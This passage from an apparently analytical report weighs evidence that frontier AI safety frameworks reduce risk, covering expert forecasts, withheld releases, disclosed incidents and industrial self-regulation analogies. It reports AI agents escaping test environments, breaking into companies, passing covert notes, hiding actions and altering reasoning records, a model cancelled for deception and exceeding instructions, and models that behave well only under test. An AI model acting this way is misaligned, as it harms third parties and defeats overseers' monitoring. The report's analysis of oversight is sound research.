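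If a misaligned model recognises tests and behaves well in them, thousands of clean trials would show only that it rarely misbehaves in tests. A developer could train one version of a model with an alignment measure and one without, as Moonshot did with its data, and compare them. If the version with the measure misbehaved less, the developer would still have to find out whether the measure had improved the model's aims or only its ability to recognise tests.

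## What experts judge and forecast about mitigations

Testers can measure how many hours it takes to defeat a filter, but they can't run an experiment to count the catastrophes it prevents, so researchers have to ask people for estimates. Some have asked experts which practices they support, and a few have asked how likely a disaster would be with and without particular safeguards.

### Agreement that a practice is good

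*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* came out in May 2023, four months before Anthropic published the first framework. It surveyed experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups on 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. In *New Survey*, a summary of the results, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report overwhelming support for many of the practices, including assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits and restricting how people can use a model.

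The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), an outside review of the survey, warns that the sample may have contained too many safety-minded people. Even a representative sample would not have shown how much the practices reduce risk, because the survey measured only agreement with them. All 51 respondents could agree that companies should run capability tests while expecting the tests to cut risk by just 1%. If half expected a 60% cut and the rest expected none, only half might agree, yet the average expected cut would be 30%.

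A December 2024 survey asked 76 experts whether 27 mitigations from the literature would reduce serious risks from general-purpose AI and were technically feasible. The experts worked in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They thought a broad range of the measures would work, but three stood out: sharing security information and reports of safety incidents, outside audits of models before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. Each had agreement ratings above 60% in all four risk areas the survey covered and appeared in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations of measures.

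All three measures produce information. An audit can raise the chance that a company detects a dangerous ability in time (the *d* of the worked example), but somebody still has to install a safeguard that works. The same three measures also led in every risk area, even for risks as different as biased hiring systems and engineered viruses, so the experts may have been endorsing good management in general more than judging how each measure would prevent a particular harm. They also gave these opinions in 2024, before most of the twelve companies had published a framework.

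*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) covers something closer to a framework. It reports a Delphi study for RAND, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States compared 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might give developers a reason to reduce catastrophic risk. They judged voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the two most promising, and put mandatory standards and mandatory audits among the least promising.

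That is only weak support for voluntary standards, because the panel wasn't very optimistic about any of the 11 and grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most of them as the rounds went on. Someone who thinks Congress will never require audits could rate them below voluntary standards while believing that mandatory audits would reduce risk far more. This may be why mandatory audits did so badly here when audits had done so well in the 2024 survey.

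### Probabilities with unspecified mitigations

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) later consulted a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among them. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new mitigations for AI, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

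On average, experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% without new mitigations and 12% with them. For misaligned AI, the figure fell from about 17% to 9%. Both estimates fell by a little under half, but even with mitigations, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different policies. One expert might have imagined a licensing law and another better filters. The mitigations also included government efforts, so the reduction can't be credited to companies' frameworks.

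The improvement was also similar for every risk, from cyberattacks to environmental harm, with average severity falling by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. This uniformity suggests that some experts may have lowered their ratings across the board to credit effort. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations would work, and they recommend a separate Delphi study to find out.

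### A forecast for named safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) named specific safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. All participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had gained certain abilities, and again with safeguards in place.

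| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards cut the median estimate by about two-thirds. They removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

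Of these studies, this one comes closest to quantifying how much a mitigation reduces the risk of catastrophe. The same people considered the same outcome, in the same year and at the same level of AI ability, with and without the safeguards. They also had to account for factors that a jailbreak test or an uplift trial leaves out, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, how long they persist and where else they could get help.

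Developers control only some of the safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the first set consisted of protections against jailbreaks and a requirement that frontier models have closed weights. The second set was a requirement by major economies that companies making custom DNA and similar molecules screen their customers and orders. A developer can protect its own models and keep their weights private, but it can't close a rival's weights or make these companies screen orders. The 0.4% figure is for both sets together, so it describes a world in which developers, their rivals and governments all act.

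The forecasters also had to guess how well the jailbreak protections would work. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so any forecaster who assumed nearly perfect protections would have overestimated the reduction. If every major economy required screening, governments would probably also be taking biosecurity seriously in other ways, and some of the predicted reduction may come from those other efforts.

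Medians can hide disagreement about whether safeguards work at all. Suppose three experts estimate the risk at 0.4%, 1.25% and 5% without safeguards and, in the same order, at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.1% with them. The median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, but two of the three experts think the safeguards do almost nothing. The median of the experts' individual estimated reductions would be a better summary.

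### How forecasters did on a question with an answer

The institute later asked a related question whose answer could be checked. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The three groups made predictions about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before its results were in. This table shows the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

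| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, and the biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

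Most of the 2025 panel thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts thus underestimated how soon models would do well on the test, and they also overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Both errors make the 1.5% estimate less reliable, since it depends on how much a high-scoring model would help a would-be attacker.

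Some months after o3's result, the median in the first survey by Parry and colleagues was still 0.3%, even though their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. If forecasters had firmly believed the 1.5% estimate, o3's result should have pushed forecasts for 2028 well above 0.3%. The panel was different, and some members may not have known about o3. But people may also react more strongly to a hypothetical event than to the same event when it happens.

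The middle half of the individual answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Even perfect safeguards would prevent only about one such outbreak every 20,000 years at the lower figure, and about one every 100 years at the higher. Experts could therefore agree on the share of the risk that a safeguard removes and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The range of answers to some questions also narrowed considerably. That may be because they learned from the trial, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people tend to move towards the group.

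### How much weight the estimates can bear

Someone who predicts the effect of a safeguard on a rare catastrophe may never find out whether they were right. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.4% and another at 1.25%. Ten years without an epidemic would favour the first expert by odds of only about 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 350 such years to reach 20 to 1. The laboratory trial gave forecasters one useful test, but it tested their predictions of how much AI helps novices, not how much a safeguard stops them.

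Agreement among many experts is also less reassuring than it looks, because they read the same papers and often work together. The study by Saeri and colleagues has many authors, including Alhajjar from the RAND study and Malcolm Murray, who worked on SaferAI's cyber risk models. Many of the study's authors also sat on its panel. If the errors of any two panellists had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the average of 272 answers would be about as accurate as the average of three independent ones.

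Some of the experts have a stake in the answers. The 2023 respondents included employees of the companies whose practices they were judging, and people from civil society, where some organisations might be hired to do the audits that respondents endorsed. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. The panellists answered anonymously, which limits what any one person can gain, but people who have spent years on a problem may still overrate both the danger and their favoured remedies.

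Small differences in wording can matter more than any of this. In May and June 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues gave a higher figure, 21%, for weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 1 million rather than 50.

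Part of the gap arises because Saeri and colleagues counted intangible harms and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. Part may also come from whether people pictured one event or added up losses over five years. In the institute's survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even with slow AI progress. At that rate, the total would pass $100 billion before 2030. Many of those losses would be unrelated to AI, but someone who adds up even the AI-related share will give a much higher answer than someone who imagines a single disaster.

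### Grading a framework with a Delphi study

Alaga and colleagues suggest Delphi studies as one way to apply their rubric. RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists anonymised feedback among the method's core principles.

In the version Alaga and colleagues describe, each panellist would first grade a framework's credibility from A to F and explain why. The organisers would then send everyone the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons. After discussing these in a workshop, panellists could change their grades. The organisers could repeat the process before publishing an overall assessment and any remaining disagreements.

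Discussion would help most when one panellist knows something the others don't. A biologist might give an F because the framework overlooks a way of obtaining a pathogen, and the computer scientists could lower their own grades after reading the explanation. Discussion would help much less with facts nobody knows, such as how long would-be attackers persist. It can bring those grades closer together without making them more accurate. Alaga and colleagues warn that panellists may follow leading experts instead of the best arguments. This is more likely in a workshop than in written rounds, since everyone can see who is speaking.

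Delphi studies also take a lot of time from experts, who are scarce. Organisers can't yet solve this by using AI models as panellists. When SaferAI simulated panels for its cyber risk models, further rounds didn't improve the predictions, although they usually do with human panellists.

Another problem with using the rubric in a panel is that it treats expert agreement as one of three indicators of credibility, so panellists could count their own consensus as evidence for the grade they had just given. They would do better to grade only the causal pathway and the empirical evidence, and let the organisers report the level of agreement separately.

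The two published Delphi panels judged types of policy and types of risk, and nobody appears to have published a Delphi study of any company's framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade frameworks as a whole.

The organisers of the first such study could ask panellists for probabilities as well as letter grades. Each panellist could estimate the chance of a specified disaster if the company follows its framework and if it has none, with separate figures for detection, blocking and substitution. The organisers could also ask questions that will be settled within a year, such as how many hours government testers will need to find a universal jailbreak for the company's next model. Readers could then give more weight to the panellists who answered those questions accurately.

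## What has been observed since frameworks were adopted

Since Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, no frontier model appears to have caused a disaster on the scale these frameworks are meant to prevent, which is very weak evidence that the frameworks work.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe without frameworks is 1% a year. The probability of three years without a catastrophe would then be 0.99³, or 97.0%. If frameworks halved the risk, it would be 0.995³, or 98.5%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.5% more likely if frameworks halve the risk than if they do nothing (a likelihood ratio of about 1.015). Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability that frameworks halve the risk from 50% to 50.4%.

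Waiting longer hardly helps, because the ratio would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe to reach 20 to 1. Even if frameworks did halve the risk, there would be only a 5% chance of going that long without one. A catastrophe would be more informative but still not decisive. One within three years would be about twice as likely if frameworks do nothing as if they halve the risk, so the same person's confidence that they halve it would drop from 50% to 33%.

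The record is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests because most of the safeguards are newer than the frameworks. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, and OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If earlier models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one before then is not evidence about whether safeguards work. Events that happen often enough to count are more useful evidence, such as problems that companies fixed, releases they held back and misuse they stopped.

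### Whether companies fix what outsiders find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, attempts to count the fixes that followed outside evaluations of frontier models. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluations by government institutes, academics and independent testing organisations, and searched for public evidence that anyone had acted on them. They classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

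| What the researchers counted, March 2023 to August 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

Only 25 of the 179 findings had a response that met the definition. The definition required the company to take a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and to document the step publicly and attribute it explicitly.

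A company that quietly fixed a flaw would therefore count as not having responded. If the researchers found all the published responses, the 86% is best treated as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true figure could be much lower. If companies publicly credited one in three of their fixes, they fixed about 42% of the significant problems. If they credited one in five, they fixed about 70%.

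Companies have some reasons not to disclose fixes. Announcing a patch can show attackers where to look, and crediting an outside tester means admitting that the company's own tests missed something. Companies may also include a fix in a new model without listing the findings that led to it. If the study period had included November, OpenAI's update to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests would have counted only if OpenAI itself had documented the change and attributed it to those tests.

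The count could also be too high, since the definition doesn't require anyone to retest the model. A company that announced a new filter could count as having responded even if the filter left the problem largely unsolved.

Even an accurate response rate wouldn't isolate the effect of frameworks. That would require comparing companies before and after they adopted a framework, or companies with and without one. The study period begins six months before the first framework existed, and the overall rate combines all these cases. The study does show that outsiders usually can't confirm that a company has dealt with a hazard its framework is supposed to cover. The Belfer Center found some policy response from governments to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those responses involved binding action.

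The study also leaves out what companies learn from their own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. Developers also fund some of the outside organisations that help evaluate their models. If a company cancelled a release because of an internal test, the Belfer Center's count of responses would not include that decision, however important it was.

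### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. An attacker with the same access could have used the model to do the same. By limiting access to selected users, many of them defenders, Anthropic gave software makers a chance to fix flaws first.

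Anthropic's framework probably didn't require the restriction on Mythos. Its main capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and automated research, and the company's August risk report has no chapter on cyberattacks. Other motives could have been enough, since Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and political anger even without a framework if criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals. So although the restriction is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales to avoid harm, it is weak evidence that a published policy causes it to do so.

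About two months later, in June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. From then on, companies had another reason to be careful, because the government might intervene if they weren't, which makes it harder to credit frameworks for any later restraint.

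OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August is better evidence for frameworks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level and that it was pausing internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

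OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the company paused training that summer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to the model's escape from its test environment, as does OpenAI. The pause is hard to credit to OpenAI's framework, because the company would probably have paused without one.

One measure, though, followed directly from the threshold decision of 7 August. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models used tools, and after the decision it extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Because the measure required substantial extra computing power and OpenAI dated it to the threshold decision, the framework very likely changed what the company did in this case.

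On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released GPT-6 Astra that month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI first offered the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

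The evidence on whether the delay made Astra safer is mixed. OpenAI tested one layer of safeguards with hacking jailbreaks, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But AISI found that month that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that avoids one known kind of misbehaviour may still engage in others.

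A few weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but has no threshold for deception. It may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI had decided that safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability must also contain any unauthorised actions the model itself takes. That would be harder with a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions.

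A model that ignores limits is also a bad product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help, which is where ignoring limits would hurt customers most. OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month. It had just disclosed another escape from a test environment, so an October release would have attracted a lot of hostile attention. Any of these reasons might have been enough, and outsiders can't tell which one led OpenAI to cancel.

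OpenAI published the system card for the successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, so the public got a newer Astra about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. If the new model is much less deceptive, the cancellation prevented several weeks of exposure to a worse one and gave OpenAI time to correct the problem, but the delay achieved little if the new model just hides its deception better. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on one form of deception, so the company was at least still testing for it.

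Cancelling a release doesn't remove the risk from using a model inside the company. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants internal development to be safe too. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind it had paused.

These three cases are a biased sample because companies publicise the releases they hold back, but not the ones they should have held back and didn't. The cases also don't match the companies' pledges very well. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries paused together. OpenAI then paused some of its training alone. An emergency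 at the company seems to have influenced that decision more than the wording of its pledge did.

### Incidents with the safeguards switched off

The best-known failures of 2026 happened inside the companies. OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them, broke into Hugging Face, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to allow full testing, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) adds that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand and had also breached a second company. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing, and they too were running without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions.

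Evaluators have good reason to switch safeguards off in such tests, since a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. But they must then rely entirely on isolation to prevent harm.

OpenAI's framework apparently did not require better protection for these models, because OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra, which was not involved. Models below the highest threshold therefore did real damage to other companies. The damage was far from catastrophic, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had set the threshold for catastrophe too high, but it does show that a rating below Critical was a poor reason to be less careful about internal use.

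OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible and would be mildly encouraging, since it would mean the safeguards were missing rather than ineffective. But a known attack is easier to stop than a new one, and the agents might have tried something else if a safeguard had blocked them.

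OpenAI's report on the incident showed that the monitoring it did have also failed to flag what the agents were doing. Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the agents had tried to hide their actions and alter the records of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". If agents can exchange notes for months before anyone intervenes, the number of incidents that companies disclose is only a minimum, because an unknown number of others may have gone unnoticed.

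OpenAI has since made its monitoring much more specific. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outsider with access to the alert records could check whether that happens. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections.

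Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. If the escape happened after the August improvements, they were too weak or hadn't yet reached the system involved. If it happened earlier, the company took weeks or longer to find it, but the disclosure would be partly good news because better monitoring may have uncovered the old failure. A rise in reported incidents can mean that models are becoming more dangerous, that companies are looking harder, or that they are more willing to disclose what they find.

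Chan also concluded more broadly from the incidents that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they have been using the model. A framework's tests and safeguards could then work well for the public product while the company is already running a more capable, less protected version internally.

### Misuse that companies catch

Reports of misuse should show whether safeguards work against real attackers, whom researchers can't recruit for an experiment. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting how it has disrupted malicious uses of its models. Each case is evidence that monitoring can find people who mean harm, and that the company sometimes acts on what it finds.

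The reports can't show what share of misuse the company catches. If it bans 80 accounts, there may have been 85 malicious ones or 8,000. A ban also doesn't show that the company prevented an attack. Most cases are likely to involve fraud, propaganda or ordinary hacking, because people attempt these far more often than they try to make biological weapons. A monitor that is good at detecting a scam repeated a thousand times may not reliably spot one careful person who asks a few technical questions.

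A company could estimate some of what it misses with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one detection system finds 60 malicious accounts and a separate one finds 50, with 30 accounts on both lists (the numbers are invented). The second system found half of the first system's 60. If the two are independent, the second probably found half of all malicious accounts, so its 50 are about half of a total of 100. Together the systems found 80 and missed about 20.

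The estimate depends on the two systems missing accounts independently, but Karne found that monitors often miss the same requests. When both systems miss the same accounts, they overlap more on the ones that are easy to find, so the company underestimates how many it has missed and could be most confident about the attackers it is worst at detecting.

Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations avoids this problem but doesn't work well for rare dangers. If one in every million conversations came from someone planning an attack and the monitors missed them all, a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one. A company would learn more by paying people to pose as attackers on ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. It could then publish the share of these testers that the staff caught.

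Outsiders may soon be able to run such a check. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin independent assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Assessors working on site could examine alerts that staff dismissed as well as the successes OpenAI chooses to report.

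## What voluntary codes and safety cases achieved in other industries

AI frameworks are too new, and too few companies have them, to compare companies that have them with companies that don't over many years. Researchers have been able to make this kind of comparison in the chemical industry, where the American trade association launched a voluntary code in 1989. About 130 companies took part from the start, well over a thousand others didn't, and the government was already collecting figures on the toxic chemicals each plant released.

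### Responsible Care

The chemical industry created the Responsible Care code because its reputation was collapsing after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. The industry association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the code's first decade.

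King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and type of product. Members of the programme were dirtier than comparable firms when it began, and then improved more slowly. After 1990, the yearly fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points at non-member firms but by less than two points at members.

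King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time and found no statistically significant difference between members' and non-members' relative improvement. They acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The data therefore don't firmly establish that the code did harm, but they show no sign that it helped.

A code without sanctions can attract poor performers because they have the most to gain from joining. A company with a bad record gets the same badge as one with a good record, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell them apart. After an accident, the company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this adverse selection and distinguishes it from moral hazard, where a company makes less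 effort once it has joined. But poor performers may also join because they want help. King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies were more likely to join too, probably because they suffered most from the industry's bad reputation.

These different motives make the effect of joining hard to measure. If companies struggling to cut pollution were more likely to join, members would do worse than non-members even if the code helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this difference using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but wouldn't by itself make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana.

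Joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it, equivalent to about four years of the industry's average progress. The method fails if a company such as Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana. The estimate also seems sensitive to how the analysis is done. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the paper, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in only a few versions of the analysis.

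The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that joining prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, or about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects whether a company joins but not how many accidents its plants have. That is questionable because a plant under such pressure might also handle its chemicals more carefully.

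Even the smaller figure is the best evidence that a voluntary code without sanctions has made an industry safer. The contrast with pollution may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies that share safety advice may use it when it saves them money.

From 2005, the association required members to have outside certifiers check that they were following the code. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Certification may have achieved little because the code never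 specified how much a company must improve. A certifier could therefore confirm that a company had a programme for reducing waste without finding out how much waste it cut.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities had a stronger reason to police one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they feared that another accident anywhere would close every plant in the country. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

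*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the institute works. About 20 people, many of them staff from other utilities, inspect each site every two years. They spend two weeks analysing the site's data and two weeks at the site, then grade it from 1 to 5. Once a year, the institute's president privately tells the chief executives every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain why on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges well-rated plants less.

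The institute can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute's inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including staff sleeping on the job. The regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

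American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. *Learning by accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, with the largest reductions at the plants that had been most at risk (cited in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). One would expect this pattern if the institute was putting pressure on the worst performers.

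It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the institute, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving none for comparison. The regulator also changed its oversight after the accident, and the number of companies operating plants later fell from 45 to 25. Changes in the electricity market might also have helped. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at reactors that regulated utilities sold to independent producers, but Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller effect after correcting problems in the data used for such studies.

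The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it sounds. If about 100 reactors ran for 30 years without one, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown a decade across all of them, at the 95% limit. There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the head of the reactor vessel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the regulator thought the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other in the country since Three Mile Island, yet it had rated the plant highly for the preceding year. The institute had also been inspecting Davis-Besse since at least 1993.

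Secrecy makes the institute's own judgements hard to check. It originally circulated its reports throughout the industry, but inspectors softened their criticism because utilities worried about who might read them. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner. Taylor and Wolak quote James Ellis, then the institute's chief executive, as saying in 2010 that the change had made discussions more candid. AI developers face the same choice, since a company may be more open with inspectors if less of what they find is made public.

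### Safety cases at sea and in the air

In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain began requiring operators to submit a safety case for each installation. An operator had to show the regulator that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them, rather than only follow detailed rules.

The main statistic in favour of safety cases comes from the Deepwater Horizon commission. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters, where safety cases weren't required, died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so better companies in Europe can't be the whole explanation. But European countries also differed in their inspectors, labour laws and working conditions. The figures start more than a decade after Britain changed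 its rules, so they can't show whether the gap existed before then.

Deaths per hour worked are also a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe, because falls and crane accidents can become rarer while the danger of an explosion grows. BP reported that its injury rates and spills fell by about 75% in the ten years after 1999, but during that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP's managers hadn't distinguished between preventing everyday injuries and controlling major hazards. In 2003, under the safety-case regime, a corroded gas line burst on one of BP's North Sea platforms, but the gas happened not to ignite.

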